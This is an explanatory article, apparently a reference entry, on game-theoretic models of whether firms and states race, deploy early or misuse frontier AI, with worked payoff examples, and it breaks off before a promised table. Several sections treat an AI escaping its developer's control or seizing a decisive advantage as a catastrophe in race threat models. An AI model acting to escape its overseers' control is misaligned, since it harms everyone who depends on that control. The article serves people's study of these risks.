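# Game-theoretic models of the decision to race, deploy or misuse frontier AI

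## How can a decision to race, deploy or misuse AI be written as a calculation?

Game-theoretic models of frontier AI describe how companies, states, groups and individuals decide whether to develop advanced AI quickly, release it early or use it to do harm. Frontier AI is the most capable AI that exists at a given time. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It applies here because a developer's best choice often depends on what its rivals do. For example, a company that spends three more months on safety tests loses little if its competitors do the same, but may lose its lead if they do not.

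In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competitors soon backed him. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that episode in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In this literature, racing means developing or deploying as fast as possible at the expense of safety. Holding back means taking the slower, safer option in a one-off choice, and pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work.

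Most of the mathematics is older than the AI debate. From 1979 on, economists modelled patent races, in which firms spend on research to be first with an invention, and asked how the number of competitors affects the speed of research. Cold War strategists studied arms races between states. The economics of crime treats lawbreaking as a choice in which a person weighs the gains against the chance and severity of punishment. It is the easiest place to start because it needs only one actor.

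### One actor

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by putting his time and resources to other use. (Utility is the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome.) The same comparison serves for a company or a state. An actor takes an action if

*pV* − *qR* − *c* > *W*

where *W* is what restraint is worth to it.

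For example, a company could skip three months of safety tests to release its model before a competitor does. The valuation, *V*, is how much the company values winning the market, which may include prestige or a founder's sense of mission as well as money. The chance of success, *p*, is the probability that skipping the tests wins the market. There is also a chance, *q*, that others respond, such as a regulator fining the company or large customers leaving, in which case the company loses *R*. The direct cost, *c*, is the extra chips and overtime, which the company pays for whatever the outcome.

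Let *V* = 100, *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.3, *R* = 60 and *c* = 10. The expected gain is 40 and the expected cost of the response is 18, so the action is worth 12 after subtracting the direct cost of 10. If restraint is worth nothing, the company goes ahead. If the regulator becomes more watchful and *q* rises to 0.5, the expected cost of the response rises to 30 and the action is worth 0, so the company no longer has a reason to prefer it to restraint.

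Restraint usually has some value. A company that finishes its tests, for example, still has a product to sell. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing towards AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that comes second also gets a positive payoff, because it can adopt the technology afterwards. In the example above, an action worth 12 would be a mistake if *W* were 15.

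Solving the inequality for *V* gives the break-even valuation, (*W* + *qR* + *c*)/*p*, which is the lowest valuation at which the action is worth taking. With *W* at zero, it is 70 when *q* is 0.3 and 100 when *q* is 0.5. Nobody can observe *V* itself, but an outsider can at least try to estimate the terms in this expression.

AI can change the result of the calculation by raising *p*, the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as an attack's chance of success with AI divided by its chance without. Suppose a criminal group has the same *V*, *q*, *R* and *c* as the company, but only a 20 percent chance of success without AI. Its attack is then worth −8. An uplift of 2 raises *p* to 0.4 and the value of the attack to 12, so the group now has a reason to attack.

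The terms sometimes depend on each other. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), the attacker's payoff is *pV* minus the cost of the attack, where *p* is the chance of success and *V* is the value of success, and *p* rises as the attacker spends more. If *V* is 100, spending another 5 makes sense only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

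The value of an action also depends on whether a response takes away the prize. In the earlier example, the company kept whatever it had won even if it was fined. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models an aggressor that faces a coalition and keeps the benefit of attacking only if nobody retaliates. If a response took away the company's winnings as well as imposing the fine of 60, the expected gain would fall from 40 to 28 and the action would be worth 0 instead of 12.

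Finally, the inequality compares only average outcomes, so a 30 percent chance of losing 60 counts the same as a 60 percent chance of losing 30. Becker pointed out that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. Increasing a punishment deters someone who dislikes risk more than raising its probability by the same proportion, and the opposite is true for someone who likes risk. Becker cited estimates for major American felonies suggesting that offenders, on balance, like risk, but these estimates are a weak guide to how a company's board weighs a fine.

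### A disaster that hits everyone

An actor's decision can also harm others. Let *d* be the chance that the release leads to a disaster that harms every actor, for example because the model escapes its developer's control, and suppose the company would lose 100 in that disaster. At *d* = 0.05, the company subtracts an expected loss of 5, finds the release still worth 7, and goes ahead. Suppose four other companies would also lose 100 each and gain nothing from the release. For the five together, the release is worth 12 − 25 = −13.

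The company alone would accept any risk *d* below 12 percent, while the five, adding up their gains and losses, would refuse anything above 2.4 percent. Between those figures, the company goes ahead with the release although it does the group more harm than good. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, and Becker treated crime as one example.

A single probability is enough to describe the risk of a one-off release. For a danger that lasts months or years, modellers use a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not yet happened. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, this adds up to 0.12, and the probability of a disaster is 1 − *e*^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard applies only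 until the disaster happens.

Gan separates the danger of using a model of a given capability, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Pausing training removes only the second danger.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab has at stake, but each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds, which is a third if there are three labs. An agreement among the labs could correct for that, but it would still leave out the losses to everyone else. Neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh include the public's losses in the firms' payoffs, though Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they took social losses into account.

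### A second actor

Once the company has a rival, *p*, *q* and *W* all depend on what the rival does. Suppose the company's chance of success is 0.4 against a cautious rival but only 0.25 against one that is also racing. If the rival races, racing is worth −3 to the company, but holding back may be worth −20 because the company would lose customers it already has. The company therefore races, even though it expects to be worse off than if neither had started racing. The response can also shift, because a state that sees a competitor pulling ahead may have more reason to sabotage the competitor's data centres than a state that is level.

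Neither side can now work out its best choice without guessing what the other will choose. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, because no driver gains by moving to the right alone. Everyone driving on the right is also an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for the people in it.

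A choice is dominant if it is best for an actor whatever the others do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would rather have two caps than one. Each decides separately whether to give their cap to the other. Bill is better off keeping his cap whether or not Rose gives him hers, and the same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps and neither gets the colour they wanted.

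That is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing (or by keeping the cap) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. At the RAND Corporation in 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. An assurance game is similar, but each side prefers to hold back if, and only if, the other does. The payoffs below are illustrative, and those for the assurance game follow a numerical example in Wikipedia's article *Stag hunt*.

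| What the two sides do | One side's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Same side's payoff, assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 2 |
| It races, the other holds back | 3 | 1 |
| It holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

The two cases differ only in the reward for racing alone. When it is 3, racing is the dominant strategy and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. When it is 1, an actor that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. The outcome then depends on trust, because an actor should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

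Arms-race theory has long dealt with this problem of trust. Abraham and colleagues trace their model to it, and in particular to the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself and so frightens its neighbours into arming too. The dilemma is most severe when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones.

### Odds of winning and private information

Many models need a rule for how *p* depends on what each side does. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes a contest function as a rule that determines the chances of winning and losing from the contestants' efforts. In the common ratio form, an actor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a lab that puts in 3 units against a rival's 1 wins with probability 75 percent. If each adds 10 units, the lab's chance falls to about 54 percent, even though it still leads by 2 units.

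Gan uses a different formula, in which only the gap between arrival dates affects the odds. A lab that arrives one year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three arrive together. One parameter sets how much a head start matters. At zero, every lab has the same chance, and at very high values the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan chose the value that makes the labs in the model devote half their computing power to research, so the 55 percent figure illustrates the mechanism but does not measure the AI market.

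In the models so far, each side also knows what the other wants, but real actors often do not. An actor's type is the set of private characteristics, such as its valuation, that others know only as probabilities. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* has two types of adversary, one that would like to attack if it could escape the consequences and one that prefers peace. Types can also differ by degree. With the numbers used earlier, an attack is worth 12 to a group with a valuation of 100 and −4 to a group with a valuation of 60. A government that cannot tell the two groups apart has to set one policy for both. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information, which they name as a limit of their model.

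### Three decisions

The same inequality applies to decisions to develop AI fast, deploy it early or use it to do harm, but the actor and the people who respond differ in each case.

The actor in the decision to develop fast is a lab or a state. In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their computing power to put into capabilities research, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer the companies in their territory. Success means arriving first. In response, rival labs speed up, governments impose controls, and foreign states may resort to sabotage.

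The decision to deploy comes after the decision to race, when a company already has a system and must judge whether it is ready for release. Customers, regulators and competitors with their own products respond to that choice. Fudenberg and Koh show why the two decisions need separate treatment. In one version of their model, a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden, and bring neither profit nor risk, until the firm deploys them after a delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the release of human-level AI as a race to pre-empt rivals. It argues that the prospect of a larger loss does not restrain players when they all share that loss, whereas in standard investment theory waiting becomes more valuable as the loss from a mistake grows.

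Misuse usually involves someone outside the lab, such as a fraudster, an armed group or a hostile state. Here *V* may be stolen money or a political aim, and those who respond are the target's defenders, the police or a state that retaliates. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, calculate the payoff for someone who tries to fool a face-recognition or forgery-detection system with a fake video. The attacker gains a reward if the fake passes, incurs a penalty if the detector catches it, and bears the cost of making the fake either way. With a reward of 100, a 60 percent chance of detection, a penalty of 30 and a cost of 10, the expected payoff is 12. The attacker compares every technique within budget, picks the one with the highest expected payoff, and attacks only if that is better than doing nothing. A detector that catches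 most kinds of fake may therefore fail to deter attackers, because they will choose a kind it misses.

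## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think it is too risky for anyone to slow AI development often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and disagrees. Either position can be correct, depending on how likely a disaster is and how much each side has to gain.

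### A worked example

Suppose two countries are developing superintelligence. Each can race or hold back, and a country that holds back still develops the technology. The country that finishes first receives a payoff of 100 and the other receives 20. If both race or both hold back, each has a 50 percent chance of finishing first. If only one races, it has a 90 percent chance. A disaster that leaves both countries with 0 happens with probability *d* if the winner raced, and never happens if the winner held back.

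If both hold back, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If both race, each can expect 60 × (1 − *d*). A country that races alone gets 100 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 20 if its cautious rival wins, so it can expect 90 × (1 − *d*) + 2. A country that holds back while the other races can expect 10 + 18 × (1 − *d*).

| What the two countries do | One country's payoff | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
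|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the other holds back | 92 − 90*d* | 83 | 47 | 11 |
| It holds back, the other races | 28 − 18*d* | 26.2 | 19 | 11.8 |
| Both race | 60 − 60*d* | 54 | 30 | 6 |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when *d* is below 0.36 (92 − 90*d* > 60). If the rival races, racing is better when *d* is below 0.76 (60 − 60*d* > 28 − 18*d*).

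Below 0.36, racing is the dominant strategy and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.36 and 0.76 they are in an assurance game, and above 0.76 holding back is the dominant strategy.

In the assurance game, each country needs less trust in the other as *d* rises. At *d* = 0.4, a country should hold back only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the other will too. At 0.5 the threshold is 46 percent, and at 0.6 it is 24 percent. A small rise in the risk can therefore make an agreement much easier to keep.

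The thresholds also depend on the payoffs and on how much speed helps. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Racing is dominant below | Restraint is dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The loser gets 0 instead of 20 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| The loser gets 60 instead of 20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| A disaster costs each country 100 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| A disaster costs each country 900 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
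| A lone racer wins 60 percent of the time | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Two people can thus agree that the chance of disaster is 10 percent and still disagree about the game. Someone who values a disaster at 0 sees a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who values it at −900 sees an assurance game. Most of the dispute about the AI race is over *d* and the size of the prize relative to the losses.

### When speed itself creates the danger

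The model that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND replaces the chance of disaster with a fixed loss. The first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which diverts resources from reducing risk. If only one country accelerates, the other develops AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives. Here *c* represents catastrophic risk, including misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers, not the direct cost of accelerating.

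Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and being first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game (a "coordination game", in the authors' terms) if *c* is larger. With the payoffs used above, *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.1, so the left side is 32. A perceived cost of 20 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 40 gives an assurance game.

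But restraint never becomes dominant, however large *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both will pay *c* whoever wins, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. In the worked example, by contrast, a cautious country that wins prevents the disaster, so it has a reason to hold back alone if *d* is high enough. The worked example suits dangers that come from the winner's own system, while the RAND version better suits dangers that the race creates along the way, such as a military crisis.

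Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. In each round, either AGI arrives and the game ends, or it doesn't and both countries earn some profit from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose that *c* is 20 and that each round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, so the countries can expect nine such rounds. In each of these rounds, a country earns 5 if both are careful, 4 if both accelerate, and 6 if it accelerates alone.

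If each country has to choose one strategy and keep it, mutual care is worth 60 + 9 × 5 = 105 to each. Accelerating alone is worth 72 + 9 × 6 = 126, so mutual care is not stable. The result changes if the countries can react and each will accelerate permanently as soon as the other does, a strategy called a grim trigger. A country that accelerates first then has a head start for only one round, and its total falls to 81. Since 81 is less than 105, both stay careful.

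The threat of retaliation works less well when AGI is close. If the chance that a round passes without AGI is only 20 percent, speeding up is worth 67 and staying careful about 61, because the game will probably end before the rival can respond. The RAND model keeps this chance the same in every round, although Abraham and colleagues accept that it could change as the technology advances. The threat also works only if each country notices when the other speeds up. Later models of pacing represent these reactions in continuous time.

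Some of the model's other assumptions could fail in ways that reduce the reward for acceleration and so favour restraint. Fast development might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down, or a country might gain by letting its rival fund the breakthrough and then copying it.

### When the two sides disagree about the risk

These results assume that both countries assess the benefits and risks in the same way. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions and differing information as separate limitations, because two governments can reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

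When the countries disagree about *d*, the less worried one usually decides the outcome for both. Suppose that in the worked example one country puts *d* at 0.2 and the other at 0.5. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would keep an agreement with a partner that shared its view, but it knows that its rival will race. It therefore expects a payoff of 30 from racing and 19 from holding back, so it races too. It would hold back alone only if it put *d* above 0.76.

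Agreement about the risk may not be enough to prevent a race either. If both governments put *d* at 0.5 but each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will race, each is only 40 percent confident that the other will hold back, and needs to be 46 percent confident to hold back itself. Both race because neither knows what the other believes.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether Washington and Beijing see the race in the same way. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues find no comparable public sign that China is trying to be first to superintelligence. But US policy is inconsistent, since the US has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced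 chips. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a government privately believes, and Rendall and colleagues add that China might start racing if it came to believe the US already was.

The two countries may also want different things. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the US concentrates on building the most capable models and China on spreading AI through its economy. A country that expects to gain mainly from using the technology loses less by coming second. If coming second is worth 60 to China and 20 to the US, and both put *d* at 0.25, China would hold back if the US did. But the US would race even if China held back, so China would do better to race too.

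### How bad is a disaster compared with losing?

In a 2026 post that the LessWrong essay also quotes, Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence doesn't work as a model for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and each side refrains from firing because the other could fire back. With AGI, he argues, building and "firing" are the same act, and a country that hasn't built it has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

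*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model in which two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains some amount and the other loses the same amount. If both build it, each has an equal chance of being first. Whichever side builds it first has a chance *d* of losing control, which is a disaster for both.

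A country whose rival has stopped will stop too if the expected harm from a disaster is greater than the expected gain from winning. If a disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, this happens when the probability of disaster, *d*, is above 1/(1 + *k*). Ash's figure of 50 percent is right if *k* is 1. The threshold falls to 10 percent if *k* is 9 and to 1 percent if *k* is 99. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game, or stag hunt, as the essay calls it.

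The harm from losing the race does not appear in this threshold, because the threshold describes a country whose rival has already stopped and which therefore cannot lose. That harm matters when a country is unsure whether its rival will stop. Suppose that *k* is 9 and *d* is 20 percent. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should stop if it is at least 44 percent sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be at least 71 percent sure. Aschenbrenner's worry about countries breaking out of a treaty therefore still applies in an assurance game, and the essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

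A reader of the essay questioned whether a disaster is so much worse than winning is good, because superintelligence could let an individual leader live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. If that makes the prize as large as the loss, *k* is 1 and the threshold returns to 50 percent. The author replied that government leaders do not consider life extension in these decisions, but that the heads of AI companies might.

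The same reader pointed out that the winner might share many of the loser's values, which would make losing less terrible. The author replied that if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, a very small *d* can make both sides prefer a race to never building superintelligence. The race would then be neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, because in both of those games the players prefer mutual restraint to a race. This cannot happen in the worked example, where holding back only delays the technology.

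### Do the reasons for racing also make it unwise?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and if states know this. They accept both beliefs, which people who favour a race hold, for the sake of argument and conclude that three dangers follow from them.

A state that expected to end up at its rival's mercy would have reason to attack the rival's project before it succeeded. A system strong enough to overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so the advantage would have to come from a sudden jump in capabilities, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Whoever controlled the system would also have enormous power at home,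 which might end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They argue that any non-negligible chance of dangers such as loss of control is enough to make both states prefer mutual restraint, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

That conclusion relies heavily on their assumption that states mainly want to survive and do not seek domination. A state that mainly wants to survive gains nothing by beating a rival that has stopped racing, since it is already safe. If mutual restraint were worth 100 in the worked example, as much as winning, racing would no longer be dominant at any level of risk. But a state that wants to dominate would still value winning, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has declared its aim of "global AI dominance".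 For such a state, the same military advantage raises both the danger of racing and the reward for it, and the argument does not show which rises more.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state that wants to survive would race. In this case, the US is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the US does not, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The US therefore builds it. It would choose restraint only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build it.

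Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoff table gives a very different figure. As printed, it makes restraint the best choice whatever the other side does, apparently because two entries are swapped. With the entries corrected, mutual restraint is worth 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that the other will. They are right that verification need not be perfect in an assurance game, but how good it has to be depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

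They are also optimistic about verification, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and so would stand out from most civilian AI. They acknowledge that monitoring would be harder if training were spread over many sites or algorithms became more efficient. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will let actors develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run.

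### When one side is ahead

In the models so far, the two countries are equally advanced. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium would suit a leading state and a lagging one. Each state either pauses, which they treat as perfectly safe, or races, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers.

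They use a logistic contest function, in which the leader's chance of winning at equal speed is

1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ determines how much a lead counts. With σ at 0.1, the leader's chance is 50 percent if it has no lead and 88 percent if its lead is 0.2. A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in lead. By racing alone, the laggard in this example would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

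A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. Here *W* is the winner's advantage, not the value of restraint. At *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at *W* = 0 it gets as much as the winner. A catastrophe harms each state by *C*, which can be larger than 1.

Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for each state. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both go at the same speed. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state prefers to join a rival's pause if *C* is more than about 5.2*L* − 1. It prefers to pause even while its rival races if *C* is more than about 19.7*L* − 1. Both thresholds rise with *L* because a state that expects to lose has more to gain from speeding up. Their formulas give these values:

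| A state will pause if *C* is above | Equal states | Leader (lead of 0.2) | Laggard (behind by 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| When its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Two equal states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it would be 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

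With a lead of 0.2, both states race if *C* is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, an outcome termed "Subversion" in the paper. Above 3.6, both pause, and no trust is needed because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did. When one state leads, the obstacle to a moratorium is the laggard, which has to fear a catastrophe more than an equal rival would before it pauses.

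A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then improves a state's chances less. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ measures only how weakly a lead affects the result.

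The model's definition of a pause also favours restraint, because a state that pauses can still win, and its win carries no risk of catastrophe. If careful development carried some risk, pausing would add less safety, and *C* would have to be higher before either state paused.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing public and official concern, but the model depends on how leaders weigh that concern against losing the race. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of falling behind competitors.

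### Leaders who think the risk is small

According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". The essay infers from these estimates that cooperation with China is possible in principle. That follows if the four also think a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, but the essay quotes none of them saying so. Company heads also do not decide what governments do.

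In the worked example, a leader who puts *d* at 5 percent and values a disaster at 0 faces a prisoner's dilemma even if the true risk is 50 percent, because leaders act on the payoffs they believe in. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, argues that the race remains a prisoner's dilemma only as long as both players believe they can race and win. If racing makes a loss of control more likely, the prize for being the only one to race is smaller than it looks, but leaders won't change course without evidence of that.

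Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the worked example, racing is the dominant strategy at any *d* up to 44 percent for a leader who thinks losing the race would be as bad as a disaster.

Sharing safety research can leave countries better or worse off, depending on whether they were already racing. Rendall and colleagues want states to share ways of keeping AI under control, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its system. Suppose that shared research makes fast development safer and lowers *d* from 0.5 to 0.3. If both countries were already racing, each gets 42 instead of 30. If both were holding back, racing becomes the dominant choice, and each ends up with 42 instead of 60.

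## How does knowing a rival's capability change the safety each side gives up?

In the models so far, each side either raced or held back, and both knew who was ahead. Real developers can also decide how much safety to give up, often without knowing how good their rivals' systems are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that a disaster can become more likely when competitors know more about each other, even though that knowledge might stop a developer from cutting safety tests because it overestimates a rival.

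### A race in which safety costs speed

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

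The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent risk of disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect that risk, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

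Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore overtake the leader if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

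The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win with a level just below 0.5. Its payoff would be almost 0.5, compared with 0.32 if the leader won. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard would have to go below 0.2 to win, and its payoff would be no higher than if the leader won. The leader therefore chooses 0.5 and wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

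A team with a lead of 0.6 could take every precaution without losing the race, but with a lead of 0.1 the chance of disaster would be 83 percent. If the two teams were equally capable, each would undercut the other until neither took any precautions, and disaster would be certain. If both instead chose complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.7.

Lower enmity makes the race safer. If *e* fell from 0.6 to 0.3, a leader with a lead of 0.3 could maintain complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects.

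### Three levels of knowledge

The chance of disaster depends on the capabilities that the teams happen to have, so Armstrong and colleagues average over all the possibilities. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
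|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition. Both teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and have an equal chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *x*/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is µ/(2*e*). If µ/(2*e*) is more than 1, both teams choose complete safety.

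A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. They rarely win, so the extra danger seldom matters to them, while a strong team has more to lose.

When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races instead. This is usually worse, because two teams are more likely to be close to each other than to both be weak. With µ at 10 and *e* at 1, a team that knows only its own capability cuts safety only when that capability is below 2. The winner is that weak only if both teams are, which happens 4 percent of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is 1.3 percent. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its lead is below 1, which happens 19 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster is 9.7 percent.

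The last row of the table is an exception. When µ is low, cutting safety does more than skill to decide the winner, so even the strongest possible team worries about losing. With *e* and µ both at 0.5, that team chooses a safety level of only 0.33 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it knew its rival was 0.25 behind, it would choose 0.5.

More competitors usually make disaster more likely. With *e* at 0.5, µ at 2 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 23 percent with two teams to 45 percent with five, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. But if µ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because the winner is less likely to have low capability.

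Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, when teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that can test its own models against a rival's is no longer in that position. It chooses between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends on enmity and µ. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

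### How much does a small lead matter?

In the model above, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the outcome. Two states each divide their effort between safety and performance, with performance equal to capability minus the safety level. The chance of winning follows the logistic contest function that Roussel and colleagues use, with *m*, the decisiveness of the race, in place of 1/σ. The higher *m* is, the more a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

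With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 5 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one.

States have more reason to cut safety when the race is more decisive. If two states know they are equally capable, their payoffs lead each to choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. When enmity (*e*) is 0.9, both choose complete safety if *m* is below 2.2. The safety level falls to 0.44 when *m* is 5 and to 0.22 when *m* is 10.

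When capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close give up safety to win. The next table applies the model to two states that know each other's capabilities, with enmity at 0.9.

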